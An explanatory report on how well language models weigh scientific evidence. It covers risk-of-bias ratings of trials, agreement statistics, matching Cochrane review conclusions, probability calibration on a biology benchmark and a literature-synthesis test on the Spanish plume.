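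The kind of source also affected the agent's answers. It deferred to the false answer in 84.0% of cases when this came from a review in a trade publication, and still did so in 54.3% when it came from a hedged post by an anonymous forum user. Schuster and colleagues found a ranking in the same direction in much smaller models, so their simple test partly predicted how a stronger agent would behave. *DRNOISE* also found that many of the failures depended on how the instructions told the agent to verify claims, which suggests that GPT-5.4 could use the evidence but did not do so by default.

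Experiments with invented facts leave out the model's prior knowledge, which matters in research. When Metales and colleagues used false claims that contradicted facts the models knew, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted them in only 16% to 31% of cases after three copies. Prior knowledge gave some protection, but it also worked against true claims, since the same models accepted only 11% to 39% of genuine updates to known facts after three copies. A model that rejects false reports because they conflict with the older literature it learned may reject a correction to that literature for the same reason.

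Prior knowledge can also make a false claim more persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among equally common mistakes from an outside source, models were more likely to adopt those that already seemed plausible to them. A claim that many papers repeat is more likely to seem plausible to a model trained on those papers, so it might need little repetition in the search results for the model to adopt it.

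## Can language models judge the quality of a single study?

A tool can give better studies more weight only if it has a quality rating for each one. Researchers have tested whether language models can supply these ratings, mainly for risk of bias in randomised trials. They give a model a trial report and the rules of a Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, either RoB 2 or the older RoB 1, and compare its ratings with human reviewers' ratings. The main attraction is speed. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9 minutes per trial, while trained reviewers took 31.5.

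In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) drew one trial at random from each of 100 Cochrane reviews. They developed a prompt on 25 of the trials and tested ChatGPT-4o on the other 75, giving it only the methods section of each report. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) gave full reports to ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3. They publicly registered their study plan in advance.

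*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested o3 on 50 trials from 50 meta-analyses and compared its ratings with those of the original reviewers and those of a panel that had not seen the original ratings. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) ran o3-mini-high twice on 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews. *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers* (Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised GPT-4 on 36 trials from a public health review.

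| Study | Model | Trials | Human ratings from | Agreement | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75 (RoB 1) | Cochrane reviews | 51%, kappa 0.22 | Lenient |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models | 100 (RoB 1) and 100 (RoB 2) | Cochrane reviews (RoB 1), leading journals (RoB 2) | Kappa 0.27 to 0.39 (RoB 1), 0.06 to 0.13 (RoB 2) | Mostly harsh with RoB 2 |
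| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50 (RoB 2) | Original reviewers, and a separate panel | Kappa 0.14 and 0.23 | Harsh |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29 (RoB 2) | Cochrane reviews | 79% and 86% in two runs, with two categories merged | Harsh overall |
| Di Pumpo and colleagues | GPT-4 | 36 (RoB 2) | The review's own authors | 47%, kappa 0.05 | Fewer high-risk ratings |

The models sometimes overestimated risk and sometimes underestimated it. In the test by Rose and colleagues, the reviewers rated 53 of the 75 trials at high risk, while ChatGPT rated only 30 at high risk. ChatGPT rated 12 of the reviewers' 53 high-risk trials at low risk. One likely reason is that the evidence for a high-risk rating, such as the number of patients who dropped out, is often outside the methods section.

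o3 was too harsh in the test by Gandhi and colleagues. It rated 17 of the 50 trials at high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and 6 for the original reviewers. It caught 5 of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, as many as the original reviewers did, but it also flagged 12 others, while they flagged only one. A review that dropped every trial o3 flagged would lose 12 that the panel did not consider high risk and keep six that it did. The prompt had told the model to rely strictly on what the paper reported and not to speculate, and Gandhi and colleagues think this instruction probably caused much of the harshness.

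Models can also differ when given the same prompt. Nyrhi and colleagues describe a general shift towards harsher ratings with RoB 2. Their figures imply that human reviewers rated 20 of the 100 trials at high risk of bias, compared with 29 for o3 and two for Gemini. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Why the agreement figures vary so much

Raw agreement can look good when most ratings fall in one category. Lai and colleagues report that o3-mini-high matched the Cochrane reviewers on 73% of domain ratings in its first run and 76% in its second, counting "some concerns" and "high" as one category. But the reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains low, so a model that answered "low" every time would have scored 79%. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.32 for the first run and 0.34 for the second. The paper's higher kappas,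 up to 0.86, compare the model's two runs with each other, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy.

Kappa, by contrast, can be very low even when raters rarely disagree. Several of these studies therefore also report a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The version for unordered categories is AC1. With two categories, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of trials put in one of the categories, averaged over the two raters.

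The two measures diverge sharply in this made-up set of 100 trials.

| | Model: low risk | Model: high risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers: low risk | 90 | 5 |
| Reviewers: high risk | 5 | 0 |

The model and the reviewers agree on 90% of trials. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

For AC1, π is 0.05 and chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so

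AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89.

By the usual labels, the same ratings show either no agreement or almost perfect agreement, depending on the measure. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 low-risk and 45 high-risk trials, and disagreed on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them high-risk, both measures would be 0.80.

AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often the two sets of ratings match. But this model found none of the five high-risk trials, which a tool that weighs evidence by quality needs to find. Similarly, in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.0 appears to have caught only one of the 20 high-risk trials, although it had the highest Gwet coefficient of the four models on RoB 2, at 0.45. o3 caught 11 but had the lowest coefficient, 0.17.

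Those figures are for AC2, a version of the coefficient that can give partial credit for near misses. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, report AC2 values of 0.46 to 0.69 for four models using ROBUST-RCT, a simpler tool with four levels of risk. A model whose ratings were always one level away from the human ones would have had about 83% weighted agreement. Because of this partial credit, and because the study covered only nine trials, its higher figures are weak evidence that models do better with a simpler tool.

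The prompt and the input also affect how well a model's judgements match those of reviewers. Rose and colleagues tried prompts that spelled out RoB 2's flow diagrams, but a short, simple prompt produced the closest agreement with the reviewers. Their model's agreement was much higher on randomisation, which the methods section usually describes, than on the overall rating (kappa 0.54 versus 0.22).

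The human ratings are themselves unreliable, which is why Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, objects to treating Cochrane's ratings as the standard. A simplified calculation shows how much this lowers the scores. Suppose half of all trials are truly at high risk and each reviewer is right with probability p, independently of the others. Two reviewers then have a kappa of (2p − 1)². The value of 0.16 that Minozzi and colleagues found for RoB 2 corresponds to reviewers who are right 70% of the time. If a model is right with probability q, its kappa with one of these reviewers is

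kappa = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Even a perfect model would reach a kappa of only 0.4. The kappas of 0.06 to 0.13 in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues would mean the models were right about 58% to 66% of the time, somewhat less often than the reviewers. Published ratings are probably more reliable than one person's, and if so, the same kappas would mean the models were less accurate than this.

Gandhi and colleagues' panel allows a more direct comparison. The original reviewers agreed with the panel at a kappa of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for o3. o3 probably did worse, but with only 50 trials the difference could be due to chance.

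### Do a model's ratings follow from its own answers?

RoB 2 has fixed rules for turning answers to its signalling questions into ratings, so researchers can check a model's logic without knowing the correct answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* using LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark covering 860 trials. For the logic test, ten models answered 22 signalling questions on each of 626 results from 201 of the trials, and rated the five domains and the overall risk of bias. The researchers then applied Cochrane's rules to each model's own answers and checked whether its ratings matched the ratings those rules produced.

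The table shows how often six of the models were fully consistent at each step. For the signalling questions, this means answering "not applicable" exactly when the rules required it.

| Model | Signalling questions | All five domain ratings | Overall rating | Every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 46.8% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6% | 38.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
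| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 84.0% | 28.1% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.7% | 37.1% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |

Almost every overall rating followed from the domain ratings, which is unsurprising because the benchmark's rule is to take the worst domain rating. But the domain ratings often did not follow from the models' answers to the questions in each domain. For example, a model might answer the questions about missing data in a way that implies high risk, then rate that domain "some concerns".

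Huang, Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores to errors that compound from step to step, but for the best model, most of the problem lies in one domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings followed from its answers 88% to 99% of the time in four domains, but only 58% of the time for deviations from the intended interventions. Multiplying the five rates gives 47%, almost exactly the observed share of results with all five ratings consistent. Without that domain, the product would be 81%. The domain has complicated rules, and the human raters in the study by Minozzi and colleagues also agreed least on it.

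The benchmark may be slightly too strict, because it counts every override of a proposed rating as an error. It is also too lenient in one respect, because a model can get every answer wrong and still be perfectly consistent.

Ordinary software can easily fix inconsistency by applying the rules to the model's answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet study found a larger gain in one group of 20 trials, where the question was whether patients had adhered to the treatment. When software derived the ratings for deviations from intended interventions, agreement with the human reviewers rose from 55% to 95%. But the reviewers had rated 19 of these 20 trials at high risk in that domain, so answering "high" every time would also have scored 95%. In the other 20 trials, where ratings varied more,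 the same change improved agreement on the overall rating by at most five percentage points.

### What can a model learn from the report alone?

A model that reads only a trial's published report might be judging how well researchers described the trial rather than how well they ran it. This could explain some of the errors. Lai and colleagues found that o3-mini-high tended to rate a trial "some concerns" when the report lacked the words "allocation concealment". Human reviewers inferred low risk from phrases such as "centralized randomization", which is one way to conceal allocation.

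In other cases, the model failed to use information that was in the report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a statement that an independent psychologist had generated the random list with Excel's RAND function, then answered that there was no information about how the sequence was generated. In 55 of the 74 disagreements that Lai and colleagues analysed, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently.

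The second part of LogiMed-RoB, which uses RoB 1 ratings of 659 trials, shows the same problem. Each model had to quote the text it based its rating on. Even when the quotation closely matched the one the human experts had chosen, the rating was wrong in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on the model.

Huang, Tang and colleagues also call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the model's quotation overlaps with the experts' by less than 80%. These made up 32% to 48% of all ratings. The label is too harsh, because with a 10% threshold the share for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46% to 3%, so most of its supposed guesses quoted at least some of the relevant text.

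Human reviewers also depend heavily on the report and may guess when it leaves something out. One Cochrane review noted that a report did not mention concealment, but gave the trial the benefit of the doubt because it came from "an experienced investigator and clinical trial network." Higgins and colleagues accept some guesses of this kind, but such guesses rely on the investigators' reputation, so a model that made them too could favour prestigious teams over careful ones.

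Besides reading the report, reviewers can check the protocol or trial registry to see what the researchers planned to measure. The models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve public protocols, even when they had identified the registration number and the prompt asked them to look. This failure explained many of the disagreements about selective reporting. But when Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human ratings for that domain wherever a protocol was unavailable, o3's overall kappa stayed at about 0.05, so missing protocols were not the main reason for its low agreement. A better tool could also supply the protocols.

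Fraud is harder to detect because raters using risk-of-bias tools generally take the report as true. An author who invents a trial can easily add a sentence about centralised randomisation, and a rater who looks for such phrases will rate the trial more favourably. One of the trials that Lai and colleagues used was later retracted. Across two runs, o3-mini-high had matched the Cochrane reviewers on nine of the trial's ten domain ratings. Lai and colleagues do not give the reason for the retraction, so this may not be a case of missed fraud, but it shows that matching expert ratings does not guarantee that a trial is sound.

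Some invented data can be detected from the report itself. If a paper claims that exactly 40% of 17 patients recovered, the figure must be wrong, because that would be 6.8 people. A model or a simple program could check for such errors, but RoB 2 does not include this check, and none of these studies tested it. The original objection is right about conduct that isn't visible in the report, though it also applies to human readers. It is too strong about flaws the report describes, such as unblinded assessors or heavy dropout. A model can find these but may still misjudge them.

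### Model drafts and human checks

Most of these researchers conclude that a model should help human reviewers rather than replace them. Rose and colleagues estimate that using ChatGPT in place of one of two human raters would cut the human assessments needed for a review of 100 trials from 219 to 149. They assume that two people agree on 81% of trials, that ChatGPT and a person agree on 51%, and that a third person assesses the rest in either case.

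This calculation measures labour but not mistakes. A model that always disagreed with the human reviewer would still need only 200 assessments for 100 trials, so replacing a reviewer with random ratings would also save work. The danger is that the model and the person will agree on a wrong rating, which nobody would then check.

In the other common arrangement, the model drafts a rating and a person checks it. *ROBOTO2*, an open-source tool from Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), shows the reviewer a preliminary answer to each signalling question and the passages that support it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, measured how much this checking helps. They fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2, on 4,321 earlier RoB 1 ratings. Two clinicians then selected the relevant passages for the model and checked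 its drafts, making 161 ratings of 24 recent trials.

About 74% of the model's draft ratings matched the reference ratings, while answering "low" every time would have matched 68%. After two clinicians checked the drafts, agreement rose to 82% for one and 84% for the other. Neither changed a correct rating to an incorrect one, but the first corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the second 18 of 43, so each left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. Because both clinicians saw the drafts throughout, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse on their own.

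### From single studies to certainty ratings

A GRADE rating adds judgements about the whole body of evidence. Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward automating GRADE classification*, built URSE, a system that rates certainty using an adapted version of GRADE with more objective rules. Huang, Tang and colleagues list URSE as using a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, so it is not a test of LLMs. On 115 Cochrane reviews, URSE's ratings matched the human ones in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44.

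Among GRADE's five reasons to rate down evidence, URSE was most accurate on those it could assess with a number instead of a judgement. Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision, measured by the number of participants, and 90% for inconsistency, measured by I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. Its accuracy for risk of bias was only 73%. It scored 98% on the methodological quality of the review itself, which is not one of the five reasons.

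Risk of bias may account for most of the disagreement in the final ratings. If errors in the first three judgements were independent and any one error changed the final rating, URSE would match the human rating 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 64% of the time, very close to the observed figure. Perfect accuracy on risk of bias would raise this to 87%. The estimate could be close partly by coincidence, because two errors can cancel out and human reviewers also consider factors that are not in this calculation.

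Some domains are easy partly because the system simplifies them. In the earlier probiotics example, the reviewers rated the evidence down partly because so few of the 624 children had diarrhoea. A count of participants can't capture the number of cases or the threshold that reviewers choose for an important effect.

Indirectness and publication bias are harder to reduce to a number, and URSE's headline results don't include accuracy figures for either. A reviewer judges indirectness by comparing the patients and outcomes in the trials with the review's question. An LLM might do well at this, since GPT-5.5 set aside results from the wrong patients in every attempt in Krishna and colleagues' study. A model would need trial registries or regulators' files, as well as the published papers, to judge publication bias.

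*Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review, found 20 studies of 12 tools. Just over half of the tools were for randomised trials, and half were still experimental and required human oversight. Its search ended in February 2025, so it does not cover the LLM studies described above.

Some reviewers already use language models to help judge study quality. For *Induction agents for emergency tracheal intubation in critically ill adults*, a review of drugs used to sedate patients before inserting a breathing tube, an LLM drafted the risk-of-bias ratings and one investigator checked them. The researchers assessed the certainty of the evidence themselves.

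## Given the same studies, do models reach the conclusions of experts?

A tool that rated every study correctly could still draw the wrong conclusion from them together. To test how well a model draws conclusions, separately from how well it rates studies, researchers take a finished review, give the model the studies the reviewers used, and compare its conclusion with theirs. The model doesn't have to search, so missing papers can't explain a wrong answer.

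Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a test of this kind called MedEvidence, with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Three annotators read the main results in each review's abstract, picked out statements that compared a treatment with a control, and turned each into a question about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect, and insufficient data. If the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer is "lower". The annotators recorded the GRADE certainty separately, where the reviewers gave it.

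They also checked that each question was answerable. Only 114 of the 329 source articles were available in full, so the models saw just the abstracts of the rest. The annotators therefore kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. They used only reviews with 12 references or fewer, to limit how many studies a model had to read.

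Of the 24 models tested, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, and GPT-4.1 was close behind at 60.4%. These scores date from May 2025, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Models that reasoned before answering did not consistently do better, and extra training on medical text did not help. A few errors were trivial. The automatic check once marked DeepSeek V3's correct answer, "lower", as wrong because it was in bold type.

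The models' accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak findings, but part of the pattern comes from the answer categories. "Uncertain effect" is mostly the right answer when certainty is low, and it was the answer the models missed most often. They rarely chose it and often confused it with "no difference".

For example, one trial compared daily COVID-19 tests with ten days of isolation for school contacts of infected people. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, because staff test results were missing from about a fifth of the schools and the confidence interval was wide. None of the 24 models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 for symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections. The interval for that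 ratio ran from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with anything from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more.

DeepSeek V3 could recognise weak evidence in other cases. In a trial of 87 premature babies, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek answered "uncertain effect" because the trial was so small, and it was the only model to do so.

### Did the models follow the majority?

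Polzak and colleagues also sorted the questions by the share of sources that agreed with the expert answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every source agreed with the experts and 41.21% of the time when none did. This is the pattern to expect from a model that adopts whatever most papers report, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek V3 does so.

One problem is that a source counted as agreeing with the experts if DeepSeek V3, given only that source, gave the same answer as the experts. For a question with only one source, agreement therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 got the question right, which partly guarantees the high score.

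A careful reader would also do better when the sources agree with the right answer. Vote counting and proper weighing give different answers only when a good trial contradicts several poor ones, and MedEvidence cannot have many such questions. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 MedEvidence questions and reports an average of 2.18 trials per question, with 86% resting on three or fewer.

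DeepSeek V3 reached the expert answer in 41% of the cases where no source gave that answer when read alone. This is evidence against simple vote counting, because a vote among those separate readings couldn't have produced the expert answer. The model must have read the sources differently when given them together. Pooling could explain this, but Polzak and colleagues found no sign of it in the written answers they examined.

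For most models, accuracy did not clearly vary with the number of sources. No model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single source, where it could not compare the number of studies on each side. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in judging what one study shows.

In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, for example, fatigue fell significantly from its starting level in patients on the drug, while the smaller fall on placebo was not significant. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduces fatigue. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference, and all 24 models missed this.

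The reviewers' method is the right one. Suppose fatigue fell by 6 points on the drug and 4 on placebo, each with a standard error of 2.5. The fall on the drug is significant (6/2.5 = 2.4) and the fall on placebo is not (4/2.5 = 1.6). But the difference between the two falls is only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.5, and could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the models to grade the evidence

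Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the model it was the author of a Cochrane review. For each article, the model recorded the study design, the level of evidence and the population, and wrote a summary. It then answered the question from its summaries. Accuracy was still higher when the evidence was more certain. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

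This was not a strong test of whether grading helps. The prompt's grading table ranked studies mainly by design, and the sources were reports of randomised trials, so most would have received one of two grades. The table didn't cover missing patients or who measured the outcome, both of which RoB 2 covers. The summaries may also have left out numbers that the strongest models would have used.

Mo and colleagues later tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered MedEvidence questions. They replaced the treatment in each question and its trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. The models mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported. Telling the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, the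 false treatments raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model.

Some models may have treated the task as a reading exercise, since users usually want a model to stick to the documents it is given. But a reviewer would question a trial of bowling balls as medicine, and a model that doesn't flag one is unlikely to flag a trial with subtler faults.

Supplying the studies reduces one kind of popularity bias. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested models on questions from the abstracts of systematic reviews. GPT-4o-mini was right about 50% of the time for reviews with fewer than 10 citations and nearly 80% for those with more than 100, probably because it had learned the famous findings better in training. GPT-5 did only 2% to 6% better overall. The models tested on MedEvidence may also have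 seen the reviews in training, which could have raised their scores.

### How far should one result move a belief?

A choice among five answers can't show how much each piece of evidence affected a model's conclusion. Researchers seldom measure this in medicine. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites a review of health care evaluations in which only 1.2% of studies assessed calibration or uncertainty.

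*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark that gives a model a hypothesis, such as that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of stomach cancer cells. An experiment has already tested the hypothesis, but its result is hidden from the model. The model sees up to 16 other results, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in lung cancer cells, and states the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis. Other hypotheses concern which genes cancer cells need to grow and which genetic variants influence a trait. The right answer is a measurement rather than an expert's opinion.

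Each new result has a weight of evidence, which is the change it causes in the model's log-odds:

weight of evidence = log(odds after the result) − log(odds before it).

The weight a model gives a result is the change in the model's log odds after seeing it. For an ideal reasoner, this equals the log likelihood ratio in Bayes's theorem. Igoe and colleagues express it in decibans, using ten times the base-10 logarithm. If a result moves a model's probability for a claim from 50% to 80%, the odds go from 1 to 4, and the weight is 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans.

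They judged the probabilities by the Brier score, which is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.81 if it isn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score, because the score also depends on calibration. AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than an unsupported one, and guessing gives 0.5. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the hypotheses it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be supported.

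The table shows results on 6,000 test problems. Igoe and colleagues made the Ibis0 models by training Qwen3, an open model, for this task. For the last column, they used known outcomes to fit a simple correction to each model's probabilities.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
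| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.733 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | not applicable |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their probabilities scored worse than assigning 50% to every hypothesis, mostly because they were too low. The correction, fitted to known outcomes, raised the probabilities without changing their ranking much, and both models then easily beat the constant 50%. But a researcher with a new kind of question has no known outcomes to use for fitting a correction.

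The design of the benchmark may explain some of this. In the drug and gene-dependency data, fewer than one result in ten is positive, but Igoe and colleagues chose the test problems so that half the hypotheses are supported. A forecaster who always said 10% would score about 0.09 if one hypothesis in ten were supported, but a worse 0.41 on a balanced test. Opus 5 scored badly on those two datasets (0.338 and 0.292). On the genetic variants, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, it scored 0.202 and beat a constant forecast of 50%. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly, so a wrong starting point is not the whole problem.

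### Overreaction

Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update a model made with the size the outcomes justified, to separate the model's use of evidence from its starting point. They summarise the comparison as a slope, β, which is 1 when updates are the right size on average and below 1 when the model overreacts.

All the models had slopes below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had the lowest, 0.13. If one result moves its probability from 50% to 80%, a weight of 6 decibans, the outcomes justify only 0.13 × 6, or about 0.8 decibans, which would move the probability to about 55%. Ibis0 without reasoning had the highest slope, 0.89, which would justify a move to about 77% in the same example. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

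These slopes exaggerate the overreaction somewhat. Models that write out a probability can give a different number each time, and the method treats this random variation as a response to the evidence.

On average, supporting results raised the models' probabilities and contrary results lowered them, but the models did not always give the most weight to the most relevant evidence. For the drug data, biologists had ranked the same drug's effect on the gene in other cells as most relevant, followed by drugs with the same mechanism and then other drugs in the same cells. They ranked a broad summary of the drug's effects across all genes lower, just above unrelated results. Opus 5 gave these broad summaries too much weight relative to specific measurements of the gene.

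That might be a mistake, but the summary describes the right drug in the right cells. If the drug changes almost nothing in those cells, it probably doesn't change the gene in question either. Igoe and colleagues accept that the model, the biologists' ranking, or both may be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5 did far better in Shao and colleagues' test, but that test's prompt stated how strongly the reports were correlated. In EDB-Bio, the model has to judge for itself how much a result in lung cells reveals about stomach cells, which is closer to how reviewers judge indirectness.

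### What training repaired

Igoe and colleagues trained two of the Ibis0 models with a reward of 1 − (probability − outcome)². This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually estimates. If it estimates that a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being true, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. The researchers trained the third model, the classifier, with another proper scoring rule.

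All three models beat the constant forecast on every dataset, and Ibis0 without reasoning followed the biologists' ranking more closely than the other models did. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so a model's final probabilities can be accurate without each update being the right size.

Igoe and colleagues then trained the classifier on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of its improvement in calibration, but practically none of its improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Only one of the three classifiers clearly beat the constant on the dataset it was not trained on. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that much of what carried over may be a tendency to start near 50%, since half the hypotheses in every dataset are supported. Training may therefore have to cover each field separately.

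More than half of the hidden results in the genetic test had also appeared as evidence in the training problems. Removing these and the smaller overlaps in the other datasets barely changed the average scores. A bigger limitation for research synthesis is that EDB-Bio supplies summaries of results instead of papers, so it tests how models judge the strength and relevance of a result but hardly tests whether they can tell if a flawed method produced it.

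### A literature of 102 articles

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested AI tools on whole articles about the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a 2025 review that collected 102 articles containing the term. It classed 18 as substantial, because the plume was their subject or integral to their argument, and the other 84 as passing mentions.

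The researchers first asked five tools to find the articles. The best, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42, and all five together found 57. The tools missed many articles because they lacked access. With a university library login, Codex found 82 articles, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

The researchers then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents), so the tools didn't have to search for them. They asked each tool to record how every article used the term.

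| Tool | Substantial articles recognised | Passing mentions classed as substantial | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 18 of 18 | 66 of 84 | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 18 of 18 | 65 of 84 | 0.09 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 18 of 18 | 34 of 84 | 0.34 |

Codex therefore classed 84 articles as substantial, nearly five times the true number according to the review. This is another way volume can distort a synthesis, because an article that mentions a claim in passing may have no evidence of its own for it. Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code supplied was word for word, so the errors came from judgement rather than copying.

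The tools were more selective when they wrote a synthesis. The substantial articles made up 18% of the collection but 23% of the articles Claude Code cited, 39% of NotebookLM's and 48% of Codex's. Their prompt included an instruction to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions.

The tools had also been told not to turn repeated but unsupported claims into facts, and not to describe anything as a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus". One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air. The original 1968 paper defines it as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles in the collection get this wrong. A single sentence can't prove that repetition caused the mistake, but the tool did have the original paper. Claude Code did better, listing the conflict between the two definitions as a problem for future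 research.

Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written them, and both rated every tool higher for accuracy than for insight. The expert who had not worked on the 2025 review gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. The prompt may partly explain this gap, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and did not ask for interpretation. The study also covered just one topic, and each tool ran once per task.

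### When the experts may be wrong

MedEvidence and the Spanish plume test treat the experts' conclusions as correct, so a model would lose marks for weighing the evidence better than the experts did. This probably happened at least once. One MedEvidence question asks whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The official answer is "no difference", because a 2015 review pooled three trials and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". In 2017, a longer follow-up of one of those trials found significantly fewer strokes with the device, and two new trials agreed.

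A more general problem is that the annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference" in the official answers, which is the same mistake that makes vote counting unreliable. Some of the models' confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" may therefore be due to errors in the official answers.

But errors in the answer key can't explain most of the gap. DeepSeek V3 matched about 177 of the 284 answers (62%). Every model missed the same 53 questions, and if the key were wrong and DeepSeek V3 right on all of them, its score would rise to 81%. That assumption is far too generous, because the 53 include the methylphenidate and school testing questions, where the reviewers had good reasons for their answers.

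Experts also disagree with one another. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to check statements in AI-written conclusions against Cochrane reviews. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was 0.52 on whether the review supported a statement and 0.66 on whether the AI's conclusion had covered the reviewers' points. The two Spanish plume experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, so their scores are a poor guide to which tool is best. Their shared complaints about weak insight and overstated agreement are more credible.

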